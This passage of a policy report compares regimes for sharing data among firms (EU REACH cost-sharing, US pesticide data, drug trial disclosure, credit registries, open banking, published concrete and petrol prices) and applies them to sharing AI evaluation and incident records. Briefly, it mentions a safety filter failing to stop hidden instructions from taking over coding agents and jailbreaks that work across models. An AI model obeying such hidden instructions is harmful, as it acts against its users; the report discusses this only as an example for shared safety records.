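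The European Commission tightened the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016), acknowledging that earlier practice had especially harmed small and medium-sized firms. Companies must now itemise the cost of each study and of administration, and a registrant pays only for information it needs. Every agreement must also provide for refunds when more companies join. If two companies split the cost of a €90,000 study equally, each pays €45,000. When a third joins and pays €30,000, the first two each get €15,000 back. Existing members can agree to waive itemised costs or refunds, but a newcomer can still insist on both.

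If companies can't agree on how to share costs, each pays an equal share of the cost of the information it needs. That default could still be hard on a firm selling two tonnes a year. In a dispute over access, ECHA considers whether each side has followed the rules and can allow the newcomer to refer to the data.

The European Commission's 2018 staff evaluation of REACH put the average cost of registration at about €153,000 per substance and €66,000 per registrant, based on the 2013 deadline. These figures come from a survey in which only 86 of 566 respondents gave usable cost information, and costs varied widely. ECHA's own fees made up 14% of the total. The evaluation notes that payments for existing data add little to the industry's total cost because they go from one firm to another. But they are as much a barrier to an entrant as any other expense, and the money may go to its competitors.

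### Withdrawals, free-riding and missing tests

About 30% of the companies in the consultants' online survey had experienced substances being withdrawn. They usually responded by changing suppliers or reformulating their products. Companies tended to drop substances that sold in small volumes at low prices, or that had worrying hazards. Removing hazardous substances is part of the law's purpose, so not all of these withdrawals were harmful.

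According to The Rose Sheet's *Never Mind IUCLID*, research for ECHA found that before the 2018 deadline, some small firms were similarly thinking of selling fewer products or reducing output to avoid registration. A firm making 1.2 tonnes of a chemical a year, for example, could avoid registering it by making less than one tonne. Data sharing probably didn't cause these problems, since small firms would have paid more if each had funded its own tests. But sharing didn't reduce the cost enough to keep every small producer in the market.

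The system worked better at preventing duplicate tests. The staff evaluation found that companies used data sharing and joint submission to meet the requirements in more than 97% of cases. In its public consultation, however, 41 respondents complained about free-riding when companies prepared joint files, and especially when they updated them. Two respondents added that good data might only attract more attention from regulators.

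Companies also carried out far fewer new tests than the EU had predicted. The EU had expected 2,135 animal studies of reproductive toxicity, but by March 2016 companies had submitted 73 and proposed another 183. Some of that gap may have closed later, since many substances were not due for registration until 2018. The gap shows that a company can pay for access to a shared file and still find important information missing. Companies could also give reasons for not testing or use results from similar chemicals, so the low numbers alone are not evidence that sharing discouraged research.

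### Did sharing bring in new competitors?

Neither the *Monsanto* decision nor the EU evaluations measured how many companies entered a market because of data sharing. In the pesticide case, several companies had offered to pay Monsanto for its data, so at least some rivals thought it was worth having. But the offers don't show whether those companies reached the market or whether prices fell as a result.

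The consultants who studied REACH heard concerns that compliance costs would force small firms out or deter new ones. These were opinions, collected soon after companies had paid to register. Some of the costs may be temporary. In a 2018 letter, ECHA told a small-business association that the price of access to a joint registration should fall significantly over time. A company that can wait may therefore enter more cheaply, but its competitors would have several more years to win customers.

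The US and EU systems differ in how they treat an entrant:

| | US pesticides | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| When an entrant can use the data | Up to 10 years after the first registration, or longer with an extension | As soon as it needs to register |
| When payment ends | 15 years after submission | 12 years after registration |
| How the parties set the price | Negotiation, then binding arbitration | A share of documented costs, or equal shares if they can't agree |
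| Who controls access | The owner at first, then EPA | Existing registrants, with ECHA settling disputes |
| Effect of a price dispute | Need not delay registration | May delay entry until the parties agree or ECHA acts |

Once exclusive use ends, a US incumbent can do little to obstruct an entrant, whereas under REACH an entrant has to negotiate with its future competitors. A sharing law could combine REACH's cost-based pricing with EPA's practice of proceeding before the companies agree on a price.

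### What would have to change for AI

AI evaluation records lose their value much sooner than pesticide studies do. Ten years of exclusive use would be about twice as long as Anthropic has existed. Some followers are months behind the leaders, so even a one-year delay could make many records useless to them. REACH's approach of sharing at once for payment fits AI better, and in the earlier invented example, splitting costs equally would more than restore the incumbent's reason to test. Regular updates would matter more than they do for chemicals, and companies complained most about free-riding on updates.

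Tests of AI models are also less interchangeable than tests of chemicals. Two companies that sell the same chemical can use one study of its toxicity, because the chemical behaves the same way whoever makes it. Mistral can learn little from Anthropic's test of Claude about whether its own model will help someone make a weapon. Even for chemicals, REACH doesn't require companies to share data on substances that are merely similar, and ECHA says this makes it harder to use one chemical's results to assess another. AI developers would nearly always face this difficulty, because their models differ.

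An AI entrant would therefore have to read the incumbent's methods and repeat the test on its own model, while a pesticide company only needs a regulator to accept an existing result. Reading the methods reveals more to the entrant, so the incumbent loses more of its advantage. A fair price is also harder to calculate, because two entrants may get very different value from the same record. A business that builds a product on another developer's model is closer to the pesticide formulator, since it could rely on the developer's tests as long as it didn't change the model much. That might help companies that sell applications, but it does little for an entrant training its own model.

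The pesticide and chemical systems can make companies pay for data because companies need it to sell their products. Most AI laws don't require a regulator's approval to release a model. An AI entrant could therefore release its model without buying the records, and if it used them without paying, a regulator would have no registration to cancel. A sharing law would need another way to collect payment, such as a fee on all large developers that funds payments for useful records. The fee could rise with revenue or spending on AI, so that small firms would not face the equal shares that were expensive for small chemical producers.

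The lack of an approval system may also weaken the constitutional case for mandatory sharing. The Supreme Court reasoned that Monsanto gave EPA its data voluntarily in return for permission to sell pesticides. An AI developer that had to give its test methods to rivals would get no such permission, and could argue that the government had taken its property. A compensation rule would strengthen the government's defense against that claim, even if developers would have kept testing without one.

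## Drug trial results that rivals can read

Pesticide makers can charge competitors that rely on their studies. Drug companies, by contrast, receive no payment for the trial results that US law requires them to post on a public website, including those from failed trials. A rival can read these results before deciding whether to continue with a similar drug. Economists have tracked thousands of such decisions, so drug trials provide better evidence than crash reports on how companies respond to rivals' failures.

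### The duty to post and how well companies obey it

The US duty comes from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which covers most drug trials after phase I, the first small tests of safety in people. A company must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results within 12 months of finishing the main measurements, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The registration and the summary both go on ClinicalTrials.gov, where anyone can read them.

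The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a company up to $10,000 a day for breaking these rules, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. A result posted a year late could therefore bring a fine of up to about $3.7 million. But *The TrialsTracker*, a 2016 paper, reports that only about one trial in five had met the deadline and that the FDA had never fined anyone.

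Compliance has improved since then. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2020 report in *Science* on 4,700 trials. Fewer than half had reported results on time, and 31.6% had reported none. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

Companies seem to comply best with the duty to post trial results when a drug succeeds. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA approved. Companies had posted results for 10% of the 101 trials that predated the duty and for all 41 that were subject to it. But a rival would often learn more from drugs that never reached the market, and the FDA says companies and researchers often fail to disclose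 negative results.

Competition makes drug companies more secretive. Kao (2025) found in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* that a company became 13% less likely to report its trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. In an earlier version, Kao (2022) found that companies in more competitive markets disclosed less, partly to keep knowledge from rivals. If a duty to share records is weakly enforced, companies may therefore share the fewest in the markets where competitors would use them most.

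Posted results can also be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared journal articles on late-stage trials in leading journals with the trials' entries on ClinicalTrials.gov. The two disagreed on at least one point in 74% of the trials.

### What companies do when a rival's drug fails

When a competitor's drug fails, a company has one fewer rival for the same patients, which is a reason to continue with its own drug. But if the two drugs work the same way, the failure is also a reason to doubt that the company's drug will succeed. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which of these reasons matters more.

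Krieger used a commercial database to follow 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, counting a drug once for each disease it might treat. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, and only about 16% of the projects that enter it lead to an approved drug. He sorted each project's competitors by disease and by biological mechanism, meaning the molecule a drug acts on and how the drug affects it. He then compared projects whose competitor had failed in the previous six months with projects of the same age and disease group without a recent competitor failure.

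| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the chance of dropping the project | Chance per quarter, if normally 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% | 2.5% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% | 1.4% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change | 1.2% |

On average, companies gave more weight to the bad news about the science than to the good news about the market. But if few other companies were working on the disease, the failure of a drug with a different mechanism made the remaining companies more likely to continue, an exception that the third row does not show.

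Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, without either company learning from the other. To test for this, Krieger looked only at young projects, most of which couldn't have finished their own trials yet, and separately left out projects close to the end of a trial. The results hardly changed. Terminations also didn't rise before the competitor's announcement.

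Some companies have stopped drug trials and cited a rival's failure as the reason. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Krieger estimates that if companies had learnt nothing from competitors whose drugs used the same mechanism, they would have ended 129 fewer projects and spent more than $2 billion on another 1,683 project-quarters of phase II trials. He can't tell whether stopping was the right decision in each case, and some of the abandoned drugs might have worked.

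Companies may choose research projects partly for what they can learn from competitors. Projects with more than the median number of rivals using the same mechanism were 24% more likely to end at any given point. Krieger attributes this to companies taking on riskier projects when they expect to learn from others' results. This can benefit each company but leave too many of them testing the same idea.

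Most of the failures in his data became known through press releases, financial reports and lists of drugs in development. His study therefore shows that companies act on a competitor's failure when they hear of it, but it does not show how much the 2007 duty added.

### What changed after the 2007 law

In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), Hsu, Lee and colleagues studied the law's effects by following 6,537 projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. Before 2007, companies generally knew that a competitor's trial existed and whether it had ended, but knew little about its design or detailed results. After the law passed, the chance that a company would suspend a project in a given year rose by 4.7 percentage points, allowing for differences between projects, companies and diseases. The average yearly chance over the whole period was 11%.

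The financial crisis began soon after the law, so comparing suspensions before and after it could mislead. Hsu and colleagues therefore also compared diseases. Leading medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in a public database, which gave academic researchers a reason to disclose theirs. Companies working on diseases that academics also studied thus had less to learn from the 2007 law. Suspensions rose more where companies ran most of the trials, as one would expect if the new information was the cause. But the estimated difference was only about 2.7 percentage points, even between a disease studied almost entirely by academics and one studied only by companies, so part of the 4.7-point rise may have had other causes.

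Companies also started fewer projects after the law. The rise in suspensions was larger among companies that were new to a disease or short of money, which most resemble entrants. Sharing failures may therefore lower the cost of entering a market but reduce the number of companies that try, because some learn that their project is unlikely to work. Dropping such a project saves money but removes a possible competitor, and an inexperienced company may give up on a drug that would have succeeded.

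The two studies disagree somewhat about the years before the law. Hsu and colleagues found that companies in those years were less likely to suspend a project after a competitor suspended one, perhaps because they mainly saw an opportunity. Krieger found that companies learnt from failures over a period that began in 1997. The difference may arise because Hsu and colleagues grouped competitors by disease and trial stage, regardless of how their drugs worked.

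Patients gained after the law, as reports of serious side effects fell for drugs from the more affected companies. But they probably also lost, because slower growth in projects meant that some diseases attracted less research. Hsu and colleagues estimate that patients with diseases that had slow growth in projects would have lost 7.6 million fewer years of life and health if those diseases had attracted as much investment as the others. The estimate is rough at best, because it compares groups of diseases that also differ in other ways.

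Neither study counted new companies. Hsu and colleagues cite Aghamolla and Thakor (2019), who found that drug companies were more likely to sell shares to the public after the law. Young companies often raise money this way, so disclosure may have helped some of them grow by giving investors more reliable information.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company can avoid reporting a bad result by never running the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Its silence makes customers suspicious, but they can't be sure it is hiding a bad result, because it may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the company must report bad results too, so the test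 is worth less to it.

This made-up example follows their reasoning. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns $9 million if customers know it is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $4 million if nobody knows. Half of all companies can test their products for $2 million each, and the rest can't afford to test.

Suppose disclosure is voluntary and every company that can afford the test runs it. Of four typical companies, two test. One finds its product safe and announces the result, while the other finds a danger and says nothing. The two that didn't test are also silent, and one of them has a dangerous product. Customers know that two of the three silent companies sell something dangerous, so they buy less from all three, and each of the three earns about $2.8 million.

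| | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if the test finds the product safe | $9 million | $9 million |
| Earnings if the test finds it dangerous | $2.8 million | $1 million |
| Average after paying for the test | $3.9 million | $3 million |
| Earnings without a test | $2.8 million | $4 million |
| Does the company test? | Yes | No |

Under the voluntary rule, customers learn that a quarter of the products are safe, but another quarter come from companies that are hiding a known danger. Under the mandatory rule, no company tests its product, so none has a known danger to hide. If the test cost less than $1 million, companies would run it under either rule, and the duty to disclose would only help. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on such costs.

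Legal liability can remove a company's incentive to avoid testing. If the company must pay for all the harm its product does, customers don't need to worry about the risk, so a bad result costs the company no more when it is public. But if the company pays only when it was careless, customers bear the rest of the harm, and the company again has a reason to avoid testing.

In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009), Dahm, González and Porteiro show that requiring companies to register every trial can be enough to get them to disclose the results, even if posting them is voluntary. Once everyone can see that a trial took place, a company can no longer blame its silence on a lack of information. But Dahm and colleagues also find that full transparency discourages companies from running trials, because companies then gain less from each one.

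### Requiring the test

One answer is to make testing compulsory. A drug company can't win approval without trials, so it can't sell a new drug without learning about its effects. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should also make them disclose the results. But regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

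Compulsory testing also leaves companies free to choose which products to develop. A drug company can respond to disclosure by starting fewer projects, as Hsu and colleagues found, or by not testing an approved drug for a second disease.

### Evaluation records when AI testing is voluntary

Developers can still choose whether to run many useful tests of AI models, and a sharing law's effect on those tests would depend partly on who saw the results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, bad news hurts a company because customers buy less. They assume that each company makes a different product, so rivals play no part. If a law sent evaluation records only to other developers and kept them from customers, a bad result would hurt sales less. Developers might still fear leaks, and they would still lose their lead over rivals when they shared a discovery. Publishing the results would expose them to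 customers' reactions as well.

Mandatory sharing is most likely to discourage expensive tests that will probably show a model is dangerous, such as a trial that measures how much it helps people do harm. Suppose such a trial cost $2 million and would probably show that the model helps beginners make a dangerous virus. A developer that had to publish the result would have one more reason not to run the trial, and if it didn't, its record would look cleaner than that of a more careful competitor.

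Registration would help less with AI than it does with drugs. A trial on people needs hundreds of volunteers and approval from an ethics board, so a company can't easily hide it. A developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing, and register the test only after a private run has gone well. A law could require developers to register large evaluations before a release, but catching unregistered ones would require inspectors with access to the developers' logs.

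Drug companies also have a protection that AI developers lack. The FDA typically gives the maker of a new drug exclusive rights for at least five years after approval, so rivals that read about a success can't simply copy it. An AI developer that shared a successful safeguard could see it in a competitor's product within weeks. The case for paying the developer or allowing a short delay is therefore stronger for voluntary AI tests than for drugs.

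### Evaluation records when the law requires the test

Requiring developers to run a test prevents them from avoiding a bad result by not looking, but they could still test so carelessly that a dangerous model looks harmless. The law would have to specify how thorough the testing must be, and an outside tester might have to repeat some of it. Even then, the required tests might cover biological weapons and cyberattacks but would probably miss dangers nobody has thought of yet, and looking for those would remain voluntary.

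It would make sense for developers to share the results of required tests immediately and without payment, since they would have to run them anyway. For a danger that a developer found through extra work, a law could offer payment or a delay before sharing, except where other developers needed an immediate warning to prevent serious harm.

Krieger found that drug companies changed their plans after the failure of drugs similar, but not identical, to their own. By analogy, an AI developer would probably pay most attention to records showing the failure of a safeguard it also uses in the same kind of product. If Anthropic reported that a certain filter failed to stop hidden instructions from taking over its coding agents, a start-up using the same filter for its own coding agent could retest it the same day or drop the product. Dropping it would leave customers with one less choice, though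 they might be better off without that product.

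## Borrower records shared among lenders

Economists have studied lending more closely than any other market to learn whether shared records reduce an established firm's advantage. A bank finds out who repays by making loans, so without shared records a new lender has to risk its own money to learn what an older one already knows. Some governments require lenders to report to a credit registry, a database of loans and repayments that lenders check before approving an application. Elsewhere, lenders join private credit bureaus by choice, and "open banking" rules let customers pass their own bank data to another firm. Unlike the drug trial studies, some of the research on lending measures whether newer firms gained customers or investment.

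### Why rejected borrowers make entry harder

In *Adverse Selection as a Barrier to Entry in the Banking Industry*, Dell'Ariccia, Friedman and Marquez (1999) consider banks that learn about borrowers only after lending to them. A bank can then refuse to renew a loan to a risky customer, who may apply elsewhere. A new bank can't tell this person from someone borrowing for the first time, so its applicants are riskier on average, a problem economists call adverse selection.

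Suppose one bank serves a town where 1,000 people seek their first loan each year. Of these, 900 will repay with interest and 100 will repay nothing, but nobody can tell in advance who will default. The bank never lends to a defaulter twice, and it keeps its good customers by matching any offer they receive. The table shows the interest rate a lender needs to break even on everyone else, ignoring its other costs.

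| Lender | Applicants | Number who will repay | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established bank | 1,000 | 900 | 11.1% |
| New bank, opening after one year | 1,100 | 900 | 22.2% |
| New bank, opening after three years | 1,300 | 900 | 44.4% |
| New bank with access to past records | 1,000 | 900 | 11.1% |

If the new bank charges 22.2%, the established bank can offer 20% and leave the new bank with only the defaulters. The established bank can therefore charge first-time borrowers nearly twice what it needs to without attracting a competitor. The new bank's disadvantage also grows the longer it waits to enter the market, because the number of rejected borrowers rises every year. Access to the records would let the new bank turn those borrowers away and compete on equal terms.

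New lenders may also be worse at judging applicants whom no other lender has rejected. Gobbi and Bofondi (2003), in *Endogenous Barriers to Entry into Credit Markets*, note that established lenders' tests of creditworthiness are likely to be more accurate. Such problems seem to affect banks' decisions. *Entry in Banking Markets*, a study of US bank branches from 1981 to 2016, found that banks were more likely to expand into counties with industries similar to those in the counties they already served, but when they shrank, they were also more likely to close or sell branches in similar counties. This suggests that banks wanted to diversify but lacked the information to lend safely in unfamiliar places.

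### A compulsory registry in Bosnia

Bosnia and Herzegovina required all its banks and microlenders, which make small loans mainly to people with little money, to use a common registry from July 2009. A private agency had collected loan data since 2000, but few lenders took part. Some loan officers spread false information about their borrowers to mislead competitors. Before then, lenders couldn't see whether an applicant already owed money elsewhere, and many people took out several loans at once.

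De Haas, Millone and Bos (2020), in *Information Sharing in a Competitive Microcredit Market*, studied what happened next at EKI, a microlender founded in 1996. They had records of 136,557 applications from the two years on either side of the change, including the loan officer who handled each one and the reason for any rejection. They expected the registry to matter most for first-time customers, because EKI already knew something about returning customers.

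| | Average before | Average after | Estimated effect, new customers | Estimated effect, repeat customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications rejected | 8.8% | 16.4% | +11.0 points | +7.2 points |
| Loans that defaulted | 10.1% | 2.8% | −2.8 points | −2.0 points |
| Interest above the market rate | 12.8 points | 13.9 points | +0.43 points | +0.20 points |

The estimates adjust for differences between borrowers and loans. They are the better guide to defaults, because the newest loans had had less time to default.

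The share of applications that loan officers rejected because of debts or missed payments elsewhere rose from about 3% to 12%, which suggests that the registry made them more cautious, though the global financial crisis might also have done so. When de Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false starting date a year earlier, the difference between new and repeat customers disappeared.

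EKI's return on loans rose by almost one percentage point after the same adjustments. Its total lending fell by about half in the first year. De Haas and colleagues attribute this fall to more rejections and smaller loans, but by their own averages, those two changes would have cut lending by only about a quarter. Fewer people may also have applied, perhaps because of the recession.

The registry made first loans smaller and more expensive. But borrowers who took their first loan after it opened and repaid two loans got a third that was 12.4% larger and 3.6% cheaper than it would have been before. Competing lenders could now see their good records, so EKI had to offer better terms to keep them.

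Before the registry, EKI had charged new customers relatively little and recovered the cost later from good customers who found it hard to leave. Once other lenders could see what it learnt about them, EKI had less reason to make cheap first loans. A sharing rule can similarly weaken a firm's reason to sell at a loss in Hagiu and Wright's model.

The study shows that compulsory sharing can make an established lender more profitable even while competition for its best customers increases. The same could happen in AI if other companies' records let an established developer avoid accidents that would have hurt it more than losing its lead did. Because EKI was already an established lender, the study does not show whether the registry brought new lenders into the market.

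### Customers who take their data with them

Under open banking, a customer can tell her bank to share her account history with another firm, which might use it to assess her for a loan or help her plan her savings. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2021) examined government policies in 168 countries. By October 2021, 49 of those countries had adopted their main open banking policies.

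To see whether these policies encouraged entry, they tracked venture capital investment in fintechs, which are technology companies that offer financial services. They compared countries that had adopted open banking with others in the same region that had not yet adopted it, using 21 countries with good data from 2011 to 2021. After adoption, the number of investments rose by about 36% and the money invested more than doubled. For a typical country, that meant another seven deals and $125 million a year. Investment in cryptocurrency and similar businesses, which have little use for bank data, did not clearly change.

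Investment reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether fintechs won customers or lowered prices. For evidence of these effects, Babina and colleagues studied a British rule that required the nine largest banks to share business customers' data with other lenders if the customer agreed. The rule covered only businesses with annual sales below £25 million, so they compared businesses above and below that threshold. In a typical year, 5.3% of businesses borrowed from a new lender. The rule raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, or about a quarter, among the businesses it covered. The increase came entirely from customers of the nine banks, and mostly from loans by nonbank lenders.

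The evidence that compulsory sharing helps newer firms is stronger here than in pesticides, chemicals or drug trials. But businesses that had never borrowed before were no more likely to find a lender. Shared data seem to have helped newer lenders compete for customers whom another lender had already judged safe.

A similar rule could work for some AI incident records. A law firm whose AI agent kept misfiling documents could ask the developer for logs of the failures and give them to a start-up that wanted the firm's business. The start-up could then test its own agent on the same tasks. The customer would decide which confidential details to reveal, and the developer would have to hand over only records of that customer's own use. But a customer has no logs of an accident in a developer's internal tests, so the rule would not have helped with the Irregular incidents.

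### When sharing gives the newcomer too much

*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2021) argues that open banking can also weaken competition. In their model, a bank and a fintech each run an imperfect test on every applicant and then decide whether to offer a loan. A lender that wins a customer must worry that its rival made no offer because the rival's test found a problem. This "winner's curse" is worse for the lender with the less accurate test. That lender bids cautiously and sometimes makes no offer even to an applicant who passes its test, which lets the more accurate lender charge more.

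Suppose a bank detects 70% of bad borrowers and a fintech lender detects 65%. The fintech has better software but less data, so getting the bank's data might raise its detection rate to 95%. The two lenders were nearly equal before, but the bank would now be far behind and compete less hard, so even safe borrowers would pay more. If the fintech had started at 45% and the data had raised it to 70%, sharing would have made the lenders equal and lowered prices.

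Letting customers choose whether to share their data doesn't necessarily protect them. Safe borrowers have more to gain from sharing, so lenders regard anyone who refuses as a worse risk. Zhiguo He and colleagues find that under some conditions open banking leaves every borrower worse off, because lenders compete less for those who share and see the others as risky.

That is a possibility in He and colleagues' theoretical model, and it depends on how accurately each lender judges borrowers to begin with. Babina and colleagues fitted their own model to data on mortgages and British consumers. They found that all customers gained, partly because many people refuse to share only for privacy, so a refusal reveals little about their finances. Their model also allows new firms to enter the market, whereas He and colleagues consider one bank and one fintech.

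The model is relevant to AI because an entrant may not be weak. A very large technology company that came late to AI could have far more computing power than a specialist developer. If it received the specialist's evaluation records, it might overtake the specialist rather than just catch up. Requiring the newcomer to share its own records would reduce that danger. The winner's curse matters less in AI, where a developer seldom has to worry that a customer chose it only because its rivals had turned the customer down.

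### Which lenders share by choice

US lenders that finance equipment such as trucks, computers and farm machinery had no good way to check a small business's repayment history until a private bureau, PayNet, opened in 2001. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, followed 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014. Each had to share records of its past and current loans, so the researchers could see how it had lent before it joined.

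One study of equipment lending treated each type of equipment in each region as a separate market and measured how often borrowers left their lenders. Lenders tended to join the record-sharing system early if their own customers already switched often, since they had less to lose, and if customers seldom switched in the markets they might want to enter. The first to join were mostly large lenders that worked in many regions and relied on statistical models, which improve with more data. Smaller specialists joined later because their own knowledge of borrowers was a large part of their advantage.

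As more lenders joined, borrowers switched more often and markets became less concentrated. Lenders that had not yet joined lost customers and market share, which eventually pushed many of them to join. Lenders gave more credit to borrowers with good repayment histories and less to those with bad ones. The study includes only lenders that joined at some point, so it can't show what happened to any that never did.

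By analogy, the largest AI developers might be more willing to share than smaller ones would expect, especially if they can use the records to train or test models automatically. A small developer with unusual expertise, in medical agents for example, might resist. But the pressure on lenders outside the exchange increased competition only because they could respond by joining. If a small AI developer can't join an exchange, as may be true of the Frontier Model Forum, the same pressure could push it further behind.

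PayNet's main condition is that a lender may read other lenders' records only if it shares all its own, past, present and future. There is no minimum number of records, so a new lender with no past loans could presumably qualify by agreeing to share records of its future loans. An AI law could treat a new developer the same way, which would discourage free-riding without shutting out firms that have had no incidents to report.

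### What AI safety records lack

Loan records are fairly easy to standardise because every lender can record the amount, the due date and whether the money arrived. In the Bosnian registry, a borrower who was more than 15 days late dropped from grade A to grade B, regardless of the lender. Developers have no equivalent standard for recording AI incidents, and even Anthropic and Irregular counted the same break-ins differently.

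Other people can also check a loan record. PayNet takes data directly from lenders' computer systems, audits the data, and compares it with public filings and other lenders' reports. It expels members that misreport. Liberti and colleagues note that in a different system, where sharing was compulsory, lenders had manipulated the information they shared, so a legal duty to share doesn't remove the need for audits. When an AI developer reports a near miss, there will often be no borrower, public filing or second company to contradict it.

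AI developers would find it easier to copy reciprocity than the way lenders look up records. A lender knows the applicant's name and can ask for that applicant's file. PayNet therefore sells files one at a time and prevents bulk downloads, so a member can't join, copy the whole database and leave. It also hides which lender made each loan. An AI developer often doesn't know which failure to ask about, so it would need to browse the records or receive alerts. Either would reveal more about competitors than a single credit file does.

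The biggest difference between credit records and AI safety records is that lenders share a pool of customers. Someone who defaults on a loan from one bank can apply to another the next day, so the first bank's record is useful to the second. Most AI safety records are less directly useful to a rival because developers' models differ. Records about things developers share, such as a testing contractor, a piece of open-source software or a jailbreak that works on several models, are more like credit files.

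Records of misuse resemble borrower records even more closely. If OpenAI closes the account of someone who used its model to write malware, that person may try a start-up next. The start-up may have fewer staff watching for abuse and, much like the new bank in the example, may not know that OpenAI closed the account. A shared record would let it check a customer's history before offering an agent that can probe computer networks. As with shared warnings about distillation, a mistake could spread to every developer, so customers would need a quick way to appeal.

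## Concrete prices and tractor sales: exchanges that favoured incumbents

Firms that share records of their own prices or sales learn about each other, whereas lenders that share credit records learn about borrowers. Each firm can then see when a rival tries to take business from it. Sharing records of concrete prices in Denmark and tractor sales in the United Kingdom probably reduced competition among established firms.

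### Published concrete prices in Denmark

Ready-mixed concrete normally keeps for only about two hours in a lorry, so most Danish builders had fewer than five plants to choose from. The concrete makers published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, often of more than a quarter. Denmark's competition authority thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly every three months, it published each plant's list price, the average price charged and the average of the five lowest prices.

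*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that the average price of concrete rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices in general rose by 1.9%. The change was clearest at four plants around Aarhus, Denmark's second city. The authority published its first figures on 8 April and its second on 5 July, and between April and July prices at these plants rose by 20% to 25%. Early in the period, individual plants' prices had differed from the local average by up to 30%, but by the end they differed by only 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

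Albaek and colleagues checked whether rising demand, a capacity shortage or higher costs could explain the increase. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994, but output was still lower than in 1991. In 1987 the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using about 41% of production capacity and 62% of delivery capacity, so a shortage was unlikely. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. Aarhus had no unusual building boom either.

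Prices rose much less in the other two regions. In Copenhagen the published figures covered only half the plants, so each firm still knew little about many of its competitors. In Northern Jutland the plants were so far apart that some may have been local monopolies, with no nearby rival to watch. Both results fit the idea that publication caused the increase in Aarhus.

The study has no comparison group of towns where prices stayed secret, and the authority refused to release its data from before 1994, so the study can't show exactly how much of the 19% came from publication. But it is hard to explain otherwise why two competing plants about two kilometres apart would both raise prices by around 25% within a few months. The authority itself noted that list and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices rose, and it officially ended publication in December 1996.

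The concrete makers probably could not have set up such a reliable exchange themselves. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to misreport its prices to a trade association, as Albaek and colleagues point out, and the authority would probably have objected to a private scheme. By publishing invoice prices, the authority gave all the firms figures they could trust. A law that punished false AI safety records would similarly make the records more trustworthy. Developers could then learn more about safety from them, but any commercial details in them would also be more useful to rivals.

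### How firms keep prices high without an agreement

Tacit collusion works best when firms quickly find out that a rival has undercut them. Suppose two concrete makers each earn $1 million a year at a high price. If one secretly offers discounts, it wins some of the other's customers and earns $1.6 million a year. When the other finds out, it cuts its prices too, and each firm earns only $600,000 over the next year before prices recover. The table shows what the discounting firm gains or loses overall, ignoring interest.

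| When the rival learns of the discounts | Extra profit before it responds | Loss in the price war | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | $0 | $400,000 | −$400,000 |
| After three months | $150,000 | $400,000 | −$250,000 |
| After a year | $600,000 | $400,000 | +$200,000 |

In this invented example, discounts are profitable only if they stay secret for more than eight months, so a public report every three months would discourage them. The rival would notice lost sales even without a report, but building projects vary so much in size that it might not know whether someone had undercut it or there was less work.

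If the firms expected the price war to last two years, a discount would have to stay secret for 16 months to be worthwhile, instead of eight. If publication made twice as many customers switch to the cheaper firm, the extra profit would double and a discount would be worthwhile after four months. Publishing prices therefore discourages discounts by revealing them to rivals and encourages them by attracting more customers, and the effect on customers may be stronger.

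Neither firm in the example has to contact the other. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets in which firms can earn collusive profits without communicating and others in which they would have to communicate first.

### Petrol prices that drivers could also read

Chile set up a website in 2012 where every petrol station had to post its prices and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Santiago's region joined in March and the last regions in July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) uses this staggered start to compare stations that had joined with stations that had not, with data from six cities between 2010 and 2013. Disclosure raised stations' margins, measured as the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, by about 9% on average, and by similar amounts at the four main brands.

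The effect varied between neighbourhoods, with margins rising by around 12% in the poorest areas and falling by about 4% in the richest. Luco also had data on where people searched for prices on a phone app. Margins tended to rise where people searched little, and rose less or even fell where they searched a lot. The search evidence is weaker than the average result, because high prices may themselves cause people to search, and some of the searches may have come from station managers checking on competitors.

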